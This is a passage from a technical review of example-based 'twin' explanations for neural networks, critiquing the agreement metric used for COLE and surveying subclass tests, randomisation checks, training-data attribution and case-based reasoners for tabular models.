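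The gap between COLE and the older schemes is much smaller on the yes-or-no datasets. LRP (0.967) is level with perturbation (0.966), and DeepLIFT is 0.017 ahead of perturbation. LRP was in effect gradient times input in these networks, which is Xplique's default setting, so anyone who uses that default on tabular data gets the version of COLE that scored lowest in these tests.

Some of the differences rest on very few cases. The usual breast-cancer dataset with 30 features has 569 patients, and the scores in the table are consistent with a test set of 57, a tenth of the total. If so, DeepLIFT matched the network on 56 patients, Integrated Gradients on 55, perturbation on 54, LRP and the local linear model on 53, connection weights on 52, the unweighted search on 51 and sensitivity on 50. Only six patients separate the best method from the worst. The one-patient difference between DeepLIFT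 and Integrated Gradients accounts for about three quarters of DeepLIFT's lead in the overall mean, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either of the two.

Kenny and Keane mention that five regression datasets gave comparable results, but do not report the scores. In a regression task such as predicting a price, two systems will almost never give exactly the same number, so agreement would have to be measured by how far apart the two predictions are.

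### Why networks with more classes scored higher

The multi-class datasets have the lowest unweighted mean in the table and the highest means for COLE. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a softmax layer help separate the classes, because the attribution methods use those weights. They also suggest that softmax may be the best choice even for yes-or-no questions, where a single sigmoid unit is usual.

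An invented network shows how this can happen. It has two hidden units and two classes, A and B. In the softmax version, the logit for A is $3h_1$ and the logit for B is $2.9h_2$. In the sigmoid version, the single logit is $3h_1-2.9h_2$, and a positive value means class A. The two versions give the same probabilities for every input. Take a query with activations (1, 1) and a stored case with activations (0.95, 1):

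| | Activations | Logit A | Logit B | Predicted class | Contributions, softmax version | Contributions, sigmoid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.90 | A | (3, 0) | (3, −2.9) |
| Stored case | (0.95, 1) | 2.85 | 2.90 | B | (0, 2.9) | (2.85, −2.9) |

In the sigmoid version the two cases are only 0.15 apart, so the search might well retrieve the stored case. The twin would then vote for B while the network predicts A. In the softmax version they are 4.17 apart, because COLE uses each case's contributions to its own predicted class, and those classes differ. At that distance the search is very unlikely to retrieve the stored case.

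Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax would therefore raise agreement here without changing any predictions. Some of COLE's advantage on Connect-4 and Nursery probably has the same source, since no other scheme treats a stored case differently according to its predicted class. The advantage is smaller on the yes-or-no datasets, which give a cleaner comparison of the weights because every case has contributions to the same output.

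### Five tests on images

In the second experiment, Kenny and Keane compared two searches on the feature layer of their image networks, one using activations and one using contributions computed with DeepLIFT. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The CIFAR-10 test used features transferred from InceptionResNetV2.

| Dataset | Features | Activations | Contributions |
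|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, transferred features | 1,000 | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |
| Mean | | 0.849 | 0.996 |

Here $k$ was always 1, so agreement is the share of test images whose nearest stored image has the class the network predicts. With activations from the transferred features, the nearest image had a different class for three in ten test photographs, so a user asking why the network called something a lorry would often have seen a picture of something else. With contributions, the classes differed for fewer than two photographs in a hundred.

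On MNIST, the choice between activations and contributions hardly matters. The standard test set has 10,000 images, and if Kenny and Keane used it, the twin disagreed with the network on 38 images with activations and on one with contributions. The mean of 0.849 for activations mostly reflects CIFAR-10, which supplies three of the five rows.

On CIFAR-10, widening the feature layer from 128 to 1,000 units lowered agreement from 0.811 to 0.783 for the search on activations and raised it from 0.997 to almost 1 for the search on contributions. A wider layer probably contains more units that matter little to the predicted class, and only the search on activations gives them full weight.

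All five networks had softmax outputs, so choosing contributions by predicted class affects these results too. A third search, comparing the contributions to all ten classes at once, could have separated this effect from the value of the weights. It would use the network's weights without treating images differently according to their predicted class.

### Agreement from layer to layer

*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) independently measured the same quantity, which it calls "label agreement", but only for activations. Yadav and Chaudhuri took 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, balanced by class, and found the nearest training image to each by cosine distance. They then compared the training image's label with the network's prediction for the test image. They repeated this at several layers to find the one where k-NN agrees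 with the network most often.

On MNIST, agreement was already 0.962 after the first convolutional layer and rose to 0.998 at the last layer. On CIFAR-10 the rise was much steeper:

| Layer of the CIFAR-10 network | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.328 |
| After the three main blocks | 0.756 |
| After average pooling | 0.877 |
| Final fully connected layer | 0.881 |

As in Kenny and Keane's unweighted results, activations follow the network closely on handwritten digits and much less closely on photographs. But the CIFAR-10 score of 0.881 is higher than the 0.811 and 0.783 that Kenny and Keane found for their own networks, even though Yadav and Chaudhuri searched the training set without first removing misclassified images. They also used a different type of network, a Wide-ResNet, and a different distance, so no single cause explains the gap. The gap does suggest that the advantage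 of contributions over activations depends partly on the network. Contributions would have had less room for improvement with Yadav and Chaudhuri's network, although activations still disagreed with it on about 12 images in 100.

The steady rise in agreement also matters when choosing where to cut a network. Later layers keep less information about the image and more about the network's decision, so the nearest image there is more likely to share the predicted class. Yadav and Chaudhuri used the last layer for their other experiments because its agreement was highest. Agreement alone isn't enough to choose the cut for a twin, because it may favour one so late that little except class scores is left to compare.

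### After the 2019 tests

Kenny and Keane later tested more kinds of network, including BERT. Summarising the results up to 2021, Keane and colleagues, from the group that developed COLE, say that the contributions method has been "widely tested on classification and regression problems" with a variety of networks and that it consistently found good factual explanations. They also report that it beat the older feature-weighting methods from case-based reasoning. The tabular results above support this for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on average.

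In some newer networks, such as BERT, only a linear layer follows the features. With a reference of zero, the versions of COLE that use DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients then retrieve the same cases, so they agree with the network equally often. The choice of attribution method can affect agreement only when more layers follow the features, as in Kenny and Keane's image networks, or when the features are the inputs themselves, as in their tabular networks.

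Later twins also retrieve cases in a way that makes agreement useless for comparing them. The COLE-HP search that Ford and Keane describe takes candidates only from the class the network predicted, so every neighbour votes for that class and agreement is 1 whatever the weights are. Ford and Keane relied instead on distances to a typical digit and on a user study.

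## What agreement does not show

A twin agrees with its network when its retrieved cases vote for the class that the network predicted. COLE's agreement score was close to 1 with nearly every network that had a softmax output. This is partly because COLE uses the network's prediction to build the query's contribution vector.

### The prediction as an input to the search

When the network has a softmax output, the algorithm in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* keeps only the row of contributions to the class the network predicts, for the query and for every stored case. The query's vector therefore already depends on the prediction that the k-NN vote has to match.

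A hypothetical programming error shows that agreement can be perfect even when the contributions contain no information about the features. Suppose the attribution function ignored its input and filled the first row with ones, the second with twos, and so on. All cases that the network puts in class 2 would have identical vectors, at distance zero from any query in class 2, and the search would pick one of them arbitrarily. Its label would also be 2, because Kenny and Keane's protocol removes the stored cases that the network misclassifies. Agreement would therefore be 1.0. With a single sigmoid output there is only one row, so the same error would give every case the same vector, and the vote would match the network no more often than a random draw from the case base.

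Real contributions do vary with the input, but using a different row for each class still pushes the classes apart. Take a query in class A and a stored case in class B that lie just on either side of the decision boundary, with almost the same activations $h_j$ in the last hidden layer. Their squared distance is approximately

$$d^2 \approx \sum_j (w_{jA}-w_{jB})^2\,h_j^2 ,$$

which stays well above zero however close together the two cases are. With a single output, the distance would shrink to zero.

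Kenny and Keane suggested that the extra weights of a softmax layer explain the higher scores. But the invented two-class network in the previous section had the same weights with either kind of output, and only the choice of row separated its classes.

In the published results, COLE scored higher on the tabular datasets with a softmax output than on those with one output. This fits the account but is not conclusive, because the two groups contain different data. Using the predicted class doesn't guarantee a match, because vectors from different classes can still be close, for example if nearly all the contributions in both are close to zero. On the thyroid data, which had a softmax output, the LRP version agreed with the network slightly less often than the unweighted search did.

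The datasets with one output do not have this problem, and contributions still raised agreement there, though by less. The five regression datasets that Kenny and Keane mention without giving scores would not have it either, because a network that predicts a quantity has only one row of contributions. For softmax networks, a useful control would compute every stored case's contributions to the class predicted for the query, so that the stored vectors no longer depend on the classes predicted for the stored cases.

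### A random case of the right class

A program that drew a random stored case from the class the network predicts would score 1.0 for agreement under Kenny and Keane's protocol. If the network classifies an MNIST query as a "4", any of the roughly 6,000 training images of a "4" counts as agreement, including the one least like the query. COLE's near-perfect score on MNIST is therefore not evidence that it picks a better "4" than a random draw would.

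The typical digits that Ford and Keane selected made it easier than the ordinary nearest neighbours did to see that a misclassified digit did not belong in the predicted class. Agreement is the same for both, because both came from that class.

Scores based on the class of the neighbours, such as the accuracy of a k-NN vote, also give little help in choosing a layer. *Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* searched for neighbours at each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18. For a photograph of a blue car, the early layers returned pictures with similar colours, the middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and some neighbours from the deepest layers shared little with the query beyond being vehicles with wheels. A user would draw quite different conclusions from these three sets. On MNIST, the k-NN vote was more accurate than the network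 at every layer except the earliest.

### Removed cases and chance

The stored cases that the network misclassifies often lie where the classes overlap. Removing them leaves fewer cases in the regions where a vote is most likely to differ from the network's prediction.

Leaving misclassified cases out of the case base also removes some of the most useful evidence. Suppose a network predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, and the nearest stored case is a borrower for whom it made the same prediction and who then defaulted. A loan officer would want to see that case. Olsson and colleagues proposed checking how many of the most similar past cases the model classified correctly. Without the misclassified cases, this check would always give a perfect result.

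Agreement has no correction for chance. In the usual version of the thyroid data, more than 92 per cent of patients have the same diagnosis, so a program that gave everyone that diagnosis would agree with an accurate network about 92 per cent of the time. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two systems had the same class frequencies but were otherwise unrelated. Here $p_e$ is about 0.85. The unweighted search's agreement of 0.988 becomes a kappa of about 0.92, and the LRP version's 0.983 becomes about 0.89, so the gap between them grows from 0.005 to 0.03. Kappa does not solve the problem with softmax outputs, though, because a random case from the predicted class would still score 1. That random case is a better baseline than chance agreement.

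### Tests that look inside a class

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of ranking training cases by their relevance to a query. They used two datasets each of images, texts and tables, trained every model ten times, and sampled 500 test inputs each time. They ran three tests:

- Model randomisation: rank the training cases for a query using the trained model, then using an untrained copy with random weights. The two rankings should be almost uncorrelated.
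- Identical class: check that the top-ranked case has the class that the model predicts for the query. This is agreement with $k=1$.
- Identical subclass: divide the original classes at random into two groups, train the model only to tell the groups apart, and check that the top-ranked case has the same original class as the query. For example, cats, ships and frogs might all become class A, and the best match for a cat should still be a cat.

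The subclass test detects cases chosen at random. If ten original classes are divided evenly into two groups, a random case from the right group would pass only about one time in five.

| Ranking by | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance between activations, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
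| Cosine similarity of activations, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The second row is Caruana's comparison of hidden activations. It found the right class much more often than a search on the raw inputs, but did no better at finding the right subclass. Agreement can therefore improve without any improvement in the choice of case within the class.

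The method in the last row did best on both tests. It compares how the two cases would change the model's weights in training. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that its score is a product of two parts,

$$\text{score}(q,x) = \cos(r_q, r_x)\,\cos(q,x).$$

The vector $r$ contains the model's class probabilities, minus 1 in the position of the case's class, which is the label for a stored case and the predicted class for the query. The first part is never negative when the two classes are the same, so it favours cases from the predicted class. On its own, it did about as well as chance on the subclass test. It resembles the choice of row in COLE, which also brings in the predicted class but does not by itself identify a good case within that class.

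Hanawa and colleagues also explain why influence functions did badly. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a query would change if a training case were absent. A few training cases have very large gradients, so the method returned them for many queries regardless of class. COLE's straight-line distance should avoid this problem, because a case with unusually large contributions is far from most queries.

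The subclass test has a weakness as a test of COLE. Hanawa and colleagues designed it to measure how plausible explanations are to users, and checked that their models capture the subclasses. But a model may capture the difference between two subclasses without using it to predict the class. If it groups cats and frogs together because of a feature they share, a frog may be a faithful neighbour for a cat. COLE gives little weight to features that hardly affect the predicted class, so it could score below a plain activation search on this test while reflecting the network's decision better.

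*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) repeated the class and subclass tests with other methods. Its own method explains a network through a simpler classifier fitted to the last hidden layer, and another method compares gradients. On MNIST, both scored 0.979 on the class test, but on the subclass test its own method scored 0.663 and the gradient method scored 0.975. On CIFAR-10, both scored 0.868 for class, but 0.486 and 0.841 for subclass. Agreement alone would not have distinguished the two methods.

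In the same paper, the researchers added a mark to some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the mark with the class. They then marked test images from other classes and kept those that the network now misclassified. A good method should retrieve a marked training image, because the mark caused the error. On MNIST, the gradient comparison did so for 97.7 per cent of the test images, the simpler classifier for 75.8 per cent, and influence functions for none. The paper gives 3 per cent as the score for a random draw from the whole training set. A random draw from the predicted class would score around 30 per cent, because that class contains all the marked images and makes up about a tenth of the data.

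This test suits a twin well because it has a correct answer and does not depend on what users find plausible. A COLE search should retrieve marked images if the mark contributes strongly to the class. But a method's rank depends heavily on the task. Influence functions failed this test completely, yet they were by far the best at finding training images with deliberately wrong labels.

### Recent tests of example-based explanations

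Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, score a set of examples as a whole. They take the gradient that the network's answer to a query would produce in training and try to rebuild it as a weighted average of the gradients of the selected examples. A smaller error means a better score. A set of nearly identical examples scores poorly because each adds little to the others. Twins that return three neighbours may also return redundant examples.

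The researchers tested sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 training documents on three small language models. Common selection strategies, such as taking the documents with the highest estimated influence, often did worse than random selection. To check the score, they trained the model for one more step on the selected documents and measured whether this made its original answer more likely than a step on random documents did.

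Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, work with predicted quantities such as house prices, so they can measure how far the value implied by the examples is from the model's prediction. They adjusted the values of some cases for their differences from the query, in small steps that follow the model's own predictions, and these cases were more faithful than unadjusted similar cases. Unlike agreement, this measure penalises a case whose value is far from the prediction, even if the case is in the right broad category. It would still give a good score to a house whose price matches the prediction for the wrong reasons.

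None of these evaluations includes COLE. The closest method in any of them is the plain search on the last hidden layer, which omits the weights that distinguish COLE from Caruana's method.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the model randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they applied it to heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

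Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method for producing sharp heatmaps, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, two of the ways to compute contributions for COLE, gave mixed results. Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of their attributions almost immediately, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible after several more layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods multiply the input by something like a gradient, and the input dominates the product, especially if many input values are zero.

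This could affect a twin for tabular data. Kenny and Keane's version of Connect-4 has 126 features, three for each of the 42 squares, and in any position only one of each three is 1. With a reference of zero, the 84 features that are 0 contribute nothing, whatever the network has learned. A search on the contributions of an untrained network would therefore tend to find positions with the same pieces in the same places. Comparing COLE's neighbours with those from a randomised copy of the network would help measure how much of its retrieval comes from the input alone, but Kenny and Keane's 2019 tests did not include this comparison.

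Hanawa and colleagues' version of the test would be too easy for COLE with a softmax output. A randomised network predicts different classes, so COLE would rank training cases differently even if its ranking within each class stayed the same. A fairer version would compare rankings only among cases of one class.

DeepLIFT, the method behind the best version of COLE, did respond to randomised weights in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). In that paper's experiments on Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation was near zero once the last layer was random. But changes in sign matter less in a twin than in a heatmap. If a single linear layer follows the features, the distance between two cases of the same class depends on the squared weights, so reversing the sign of any weight does not change the distance.

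*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. If every reasonable network has to use the same pixels, similar heatmaps from different networks don't indicate a fault in the heatmap method.

Agreement can also be high for a network that has memorised randomly shuffled labels. Such a network would still predict the stored labels of most of its cases, so the protocol would remove few of them. With a softmax output, a COLE twin should then agree with the network on nearly every test input. But a user could learn nothing about the task from the retrieved cases, because their labels have no connection with the inputs.

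### When attribution methods disagree

COLE can use any attribution method, and different methods can retrieve different neighbours even when agreement is the same. Suppose the invented house network classifies houses as worth more than €240,000 or not. The query has location 8 and floorspace 5, one stored house has location 0 and floorspace 5, and the other has location 8 and floorspace 6. All three are above the threshold, so the predicted class is the same whichever stored house is retrieved.

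LRP, which gives location no credit at either score, retrieves the first stored house, and DeepLIFT retrieves the second. Both twins agree with the network equally well, but one would show the buyer a house in the worst location and the other a house in the same location as theirs. On Connect-4, all three versions of COLE had an agreement of 1.000, which does not show how often they retrieved the same position.

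It is hard to settle the matter by choosing the most faithful attribution method. Poché and colleagues cite work by Fel and others that questions whether attribution methods capture a network's internal process at all, and they consider the feature weights used to retrieve cases just as open to question. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that, of the three measures it examines, no two always rank explanations in the same order, and concludes that choosing one of them "is not a neutral measurement choice".

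*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti that compared explanations with background knowledge about which features matter. Explanation methods that listed important features left out some relevant features or gave relevant features the wrong weights. Stefanowski concludes that high fidelity to a model's predictions does not always make an explanation correct or useful.

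### Matching the network and matching the truth

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, distinguishes between how well a simple stand-in for a network reproduces the network's outputs and how well it predicts the real outcome. Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model on a dataset of medical insurance costs, then trained a second linear model only to imitate the network. The scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

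| Model | $R^2$ on real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear model trained to imitate the network | 0.67 |

The imitation matched the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92, yet it predicted real costs worse than a linear model fitted without using the network. It was unlikely to beat that model, since ordinary linear regression finds the best linear fit to its training data. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows that the 8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs that the imitation missed included much of what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

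For a classification twin, high agreement limits how far its accuracy can differ from the network's. A twin with an agreement of 0.70 could still be far less accurate than its network.

High agreement does not show that the network itself is reliable. In Eshbaugh's test on California house prices, the network learned from districts with middling incomes. Its imitation matched it equally well in those districts and in the richest tenth, with a fidelity $R^2$ of about 0.65 in both. But the network predicted prices better than its imitation in the middle districts and worse in the richest, where it had become unreliable. Similarly, a twin can still agree closely with a network that has started to make bad predictions on a new kind of customer, and it will go on retrieving cases that support those predictions.

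### Similar cases and influential cases

Readers may take a retrieved case to be the reason the network made its prediction. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe example-based methods in general as aiming to establish "causal links between training data and model behavior". Poché and colleagues distinguish similar examples, which are the cases closest to the query according to the model, from influential instances, which are the training cases with the greatest effect on the model itself.

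A twin retrieves similar examples, whether or not they affected the network. It could even retrieve a photograph that someone added to the case base after training, which cannot have affected the network.

Even a case that was in the training data may have had little effect. In a softmax network, a training case with label $y$ changes the weight from hidden unit $j$ to class $c$ in proportion to

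$$(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y])\,h_j ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ and the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the first factor is −0.01 for that class. At a probability of 0.6 it is −0.4, forty times as large. A query that the network classifies confidently tends to have confidently classified neighbours, since cases with close contributions have close logits. By the end of training, these neighbours are among the cases that change the network least. They may still have mattered early in training, before the network had learned them. Schoenegger and Roth cite an argument by Hammoudeh and Lowd that methods which rely on gradients underestimate influential cases for this reason.

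The direct test of whether a prediction depends on the retrieved cases is to remove them and retrain the network. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest training images by cosine distance in the last layer. On MNIST, the predicted label changed for at most 1 per cent of the test images. On CIFAR-10, it changed for 21.2 per cent when one neighbour was removed and 19.5 per cent when 20 were.

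If the missing neighbours had caused these changes, removing 20 should have had more effect than removing one. On CIFAR-10, the loss on the test image fell in about 70 per cent of cases, so the network usually did better without the neighbours. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the missing ones. Retraining alone may also explain many of the changes. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of a training case varies with the random starting weights and the composition of training batches. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained the network on all the images, so their figures cannot separate the effect of removing neighbours from the effect of retraining.

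Later experiments have better controls. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses only test inputs that the network classified correctly in five separate training runs. It removes increasing numbers of the top-ranked training cases, retrains three times for each number, and counts how many test inputs the network then misclassifies, which takes 1,800 training runs per experiment. Its baseline removes random training cases of the test input's class. To beat the baseline, a method has to do better than random cases of the right class, a comparison that agreement lacks.

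*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) removed the images that its method rated as the strongest support for a prediction and retrained the network six times. The predicted label often stayed the same, but the network's average confidence fell. Removing random images of the same class did not lower it. So even images chosen for their influence may not be necessary for a prediction, and there is less reason to expect an effect from removing a neighbour chosen only for its similarity.

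The usual measure of influence is now the Linear Datamodeling Score. Researchers retrain a network on many random subsets of its training data and correlate the outputs with those that an attribution method predicts for each subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reduced the number of retrainings needed by a factor of two to five. One could score COLE the same way, by adding up the similarity between the query and the stored cases in each subset.

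A good result would still not establish that the retrieved cases reflect the trained network's decision. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applied four influence methods to networks with random weights. One, TRAK, consistently scored above the baseline on the Linear Datamodeling Score and at finding mislabeled training cases. Those networks had not learned anything, so TRAK's scores must have reflected the data and the network's design.

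## Twins for other models, and predicting from the cases alone

Keane and Kenny pointed out in 2019 that the black box in a twin-system can be any opaque model, not only a neural network, as long as a description of it can be mapped onto a more interpretable twin. Research groups in Sweden and Norway have since built such twins for tabular data. Both found a case-based reasoner that predicted better than the model it was meant to explain, which raises the question of whether the black box is still needed.

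### A twin for flight delays

Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, set out to explain a model that predicts how many minutes late a flight will take off. They built the model with XGBoost, which trains a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model had 500 trees, too many for a person to follow, but XGBoost also gives each feature an importance score for the model as a whole. They trained the model on 5.9 million records of European flights from May to August 2019, with 42 features such as the weather and the status of the aircraft's previous flight.

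The twin uses the importance scores as global feature weights. For a numerical feature, it divides the difference between two flights by the feature's range. It then retrieves the three nearest flights and predicts the average of their delays. Because each named feature has a single weight, an expert can adjust the twin by hand, for example by raising the weight of the delay on the previous flight.

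Ahmed and colleagues tested both models on 158,147 records from the first five days of September and October:

| | Case-based reasoner | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 5.88 minutes | 9.22 minutes |
| Predictions within 5 minutes | 64% | 38% |
| Predictions within 2 minutes | 41% | 16% |

They conclude that the twin is unnecessary here because the interpretable model is also the more accurate one. They write that a twin would have been preferable if the case-based reasoner had been less accurate.

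The comparison probably favoured the case-based reasoner. Ahmed and colleagues computed its predictions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each record from all the others. This only makes sense if the tested record belongs to the pool being searched, so the pool must have contained other records from the same ten days, whereas XGBoost was trained on nothing later than August. A neighbour could be a flight from the same airport on the same stormy afternoon, or even the same flight at a different time before departure, if the data include several records per flight. A fair test would have limited the search to the records from May to August.

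In a later paper from the same group, *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) did give both models the same training data. They generated 180,000 artificial flights by making small changes to real ones, then trained on 144,000 and tested on 36,000. XGBoost was now slightly more accurate, with a mean error of 0.152 minutes against 0.167 for the case-based reasoner, even though artificial flights should suit a nearest-neighbour search, because most test flights have near-copies in the training data. The case-based reasoner was close enough to be a usable substitute, but it no longer had the large advantage it had in 2022.

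The 2022 figures also show that a reasoner can be too accurate to be a good twin. For any flight, the gap between two predictions is at least as large as the difference between their errors. Averaged over all the flights, this gives

$$\text{mean gap between the two predictions} \;\ge\; 9.22 - 5.88 = 3.34 \text{ minutes}.$$

The three flights that the search retrieves therefore explain a different prediction from XGBoost's. On the artificial flights, however, the two predictions differed by at most 1.22 minutes, and Islam and colleagues call the models functionally equivalent.

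Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless used their case-based reasoner as a benchmark for LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain XGBoost by listing important features. SHAP divides a prediction among the features according to how much each one changes it, averaged over combinations of the other features. To get comparable lists from the case-based reasoner, the researchers multiplied each feature's value by its weight and rescaled the products to add up to the predicted delay. The reasoner itself predicts by averaging three past delays, not by adding up such products. A disagreement between SHAP and this benchmark may therefore mean that SHAP is wrong about XGBoost, that the two models work differently, or that the products misdescribe the reasoner. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the models might account for SHAP's scores and draw no conclusion about which list is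 valid.

### A case base for each class

Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, built a twin for classifiers with several classes. Each class has its own case base, run by a separate program called an agent. Each agent takes its feature weights from the black box's SHAP values for its class, so a feature can, for example, count heavily among good wines and hardly at all among poor ones. Experts can change the weights, add features or remove invalid cases.

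To explain a prediction, the system works as follows:

1. It passes the query to every agent, and each returns its most similar case with a similarity score.
2. It selects the case with the highest score overall.
3. If that case belongs to the class that the black box predicted, the system shows it as a supportive explanation.
4. If the case belongs to another class, the system shows it as a contrastive explanation, an example that speaks against the prediction.

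The similarity score appears beside the case as a measure of confidence. Unlike COLE on a softmax network, this search does not use the black box's prediction, so a mismatch between the case and the prediction is informative, and the user sees it.

Bayrak and Bach call the share of predictions with a supportive case the support score. It is the same as agreement with $k=1$. They do not want it to be as high as possible, however. An explainer should support a model's predictions about as often as they are right, so they define

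$$\text{rigidity} = \left|\,1-\frac{\text{support}}{\text{accuracy}}\,\right|,$$

where zero is best. They tested the system on small neural networks for three tasks:

| Task | Test cases | Network's accuracy | Support | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of depression, from a student questionnaire | 21 | 0.24 | 0.476 | 0.984 |
| Use of a back-pain app | 69 | 0.58 | 0.696 | 0.199 |
| Quality of wine | 1,950 | 0.77 | 0.990 | 0.220 |

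The last rigidity score does not follow from the formula, which gives about 0.285.

Rigidity depends only on the total numbers of wrong predictions and contrastive cases, so it cannot show whether the contrastive cases accompany the wrong predictions. On the wine data, the network misclassified about 450 wines but the system produced only 20 contrastive cases, so at least 430 wrong predictions came with a case that seemed to confirm them. Even a rigidity of zero would not rule this out, since an explainer could support every wrong prediction and contradict an equal number of right ones. Counting the contrastive cases separately for right and wrong predictions would show how many accompany each.

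In the depression task, the network was right for about 5 of 21 students, which is worse than guessing at random among three classes. A case-based reasoner on its own reached an accuracy of 0.52 after Bayrak and Bach added a feature counting how many of a student's answers matched those experts expect from a person with depression. The test is tiny, but there would be little point in explaining a network this inaccurate.

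### The argument for dropping the black box

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against explaining black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields should instead use models that are interpretable in themselves. Her argument rests on one claim about accuracy and another about faithfulness.

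Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. When data come as a table of meaningful features, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by correcting errors in the data and false assumptions, which they found because they could see what a model was doing. Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs, yet three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

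Rudin argues that a separate model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even an explanation whose predictions always matched could be unfaithful, because it could rely on different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a nonzero weight, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation is also a second model that can go wrong, so there are two to check.

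A twin leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so no accuracy is lost, and an organisation that has already tested its network does not have to test a new one. This is a good argument for using a twin instead of an interpretable model where the interpretable model would predict worse, as plain k-NN did on the datasets that Kenny and Keane chose. The argument is weaker for the flight data, on which a k-NN search with suitable weights came close to XGBoost or beat it.

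It also seems weaker the better the twin is, because a twin that nearly always agrees with its network is nearly as accurate and could make the predictions itself. COLE on a softmax network could not do this, because its search needs the network's prediction. Measuring how much accuracy would be lost by replacing the network requires a search that does not use that prediction.

Rudin's 2018 paper names case-based reasoning as a possible form for interpretable models in complex domains. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, lists modern case-based reasoning among ten challenges for the field. One technique it describes is k-NN in a latent space, where a network turns each input into a list of numbers and the nearest stored cases determine the class.

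### Letting the neighbours vote

Such a system keeps the network up to its embedding, the list of latent features that the network computes for an input. It replaces the output layer, which normally turns the embedding into class scores, with a k-NN vote among the stored embeddings. In Keane and Kenny's terms, it is a pipeline rather than a twin.

*Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* calls its version EBE-DNN. The researchers searched ResNet18 layer by layer on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, giving each of the $k$ nearest training images one vote. They recommend $k=10$ for CIFAR-10, where it best balanced accuracy with a short list of examples, but the choice of $k$ mattered much less than the choice of layer.

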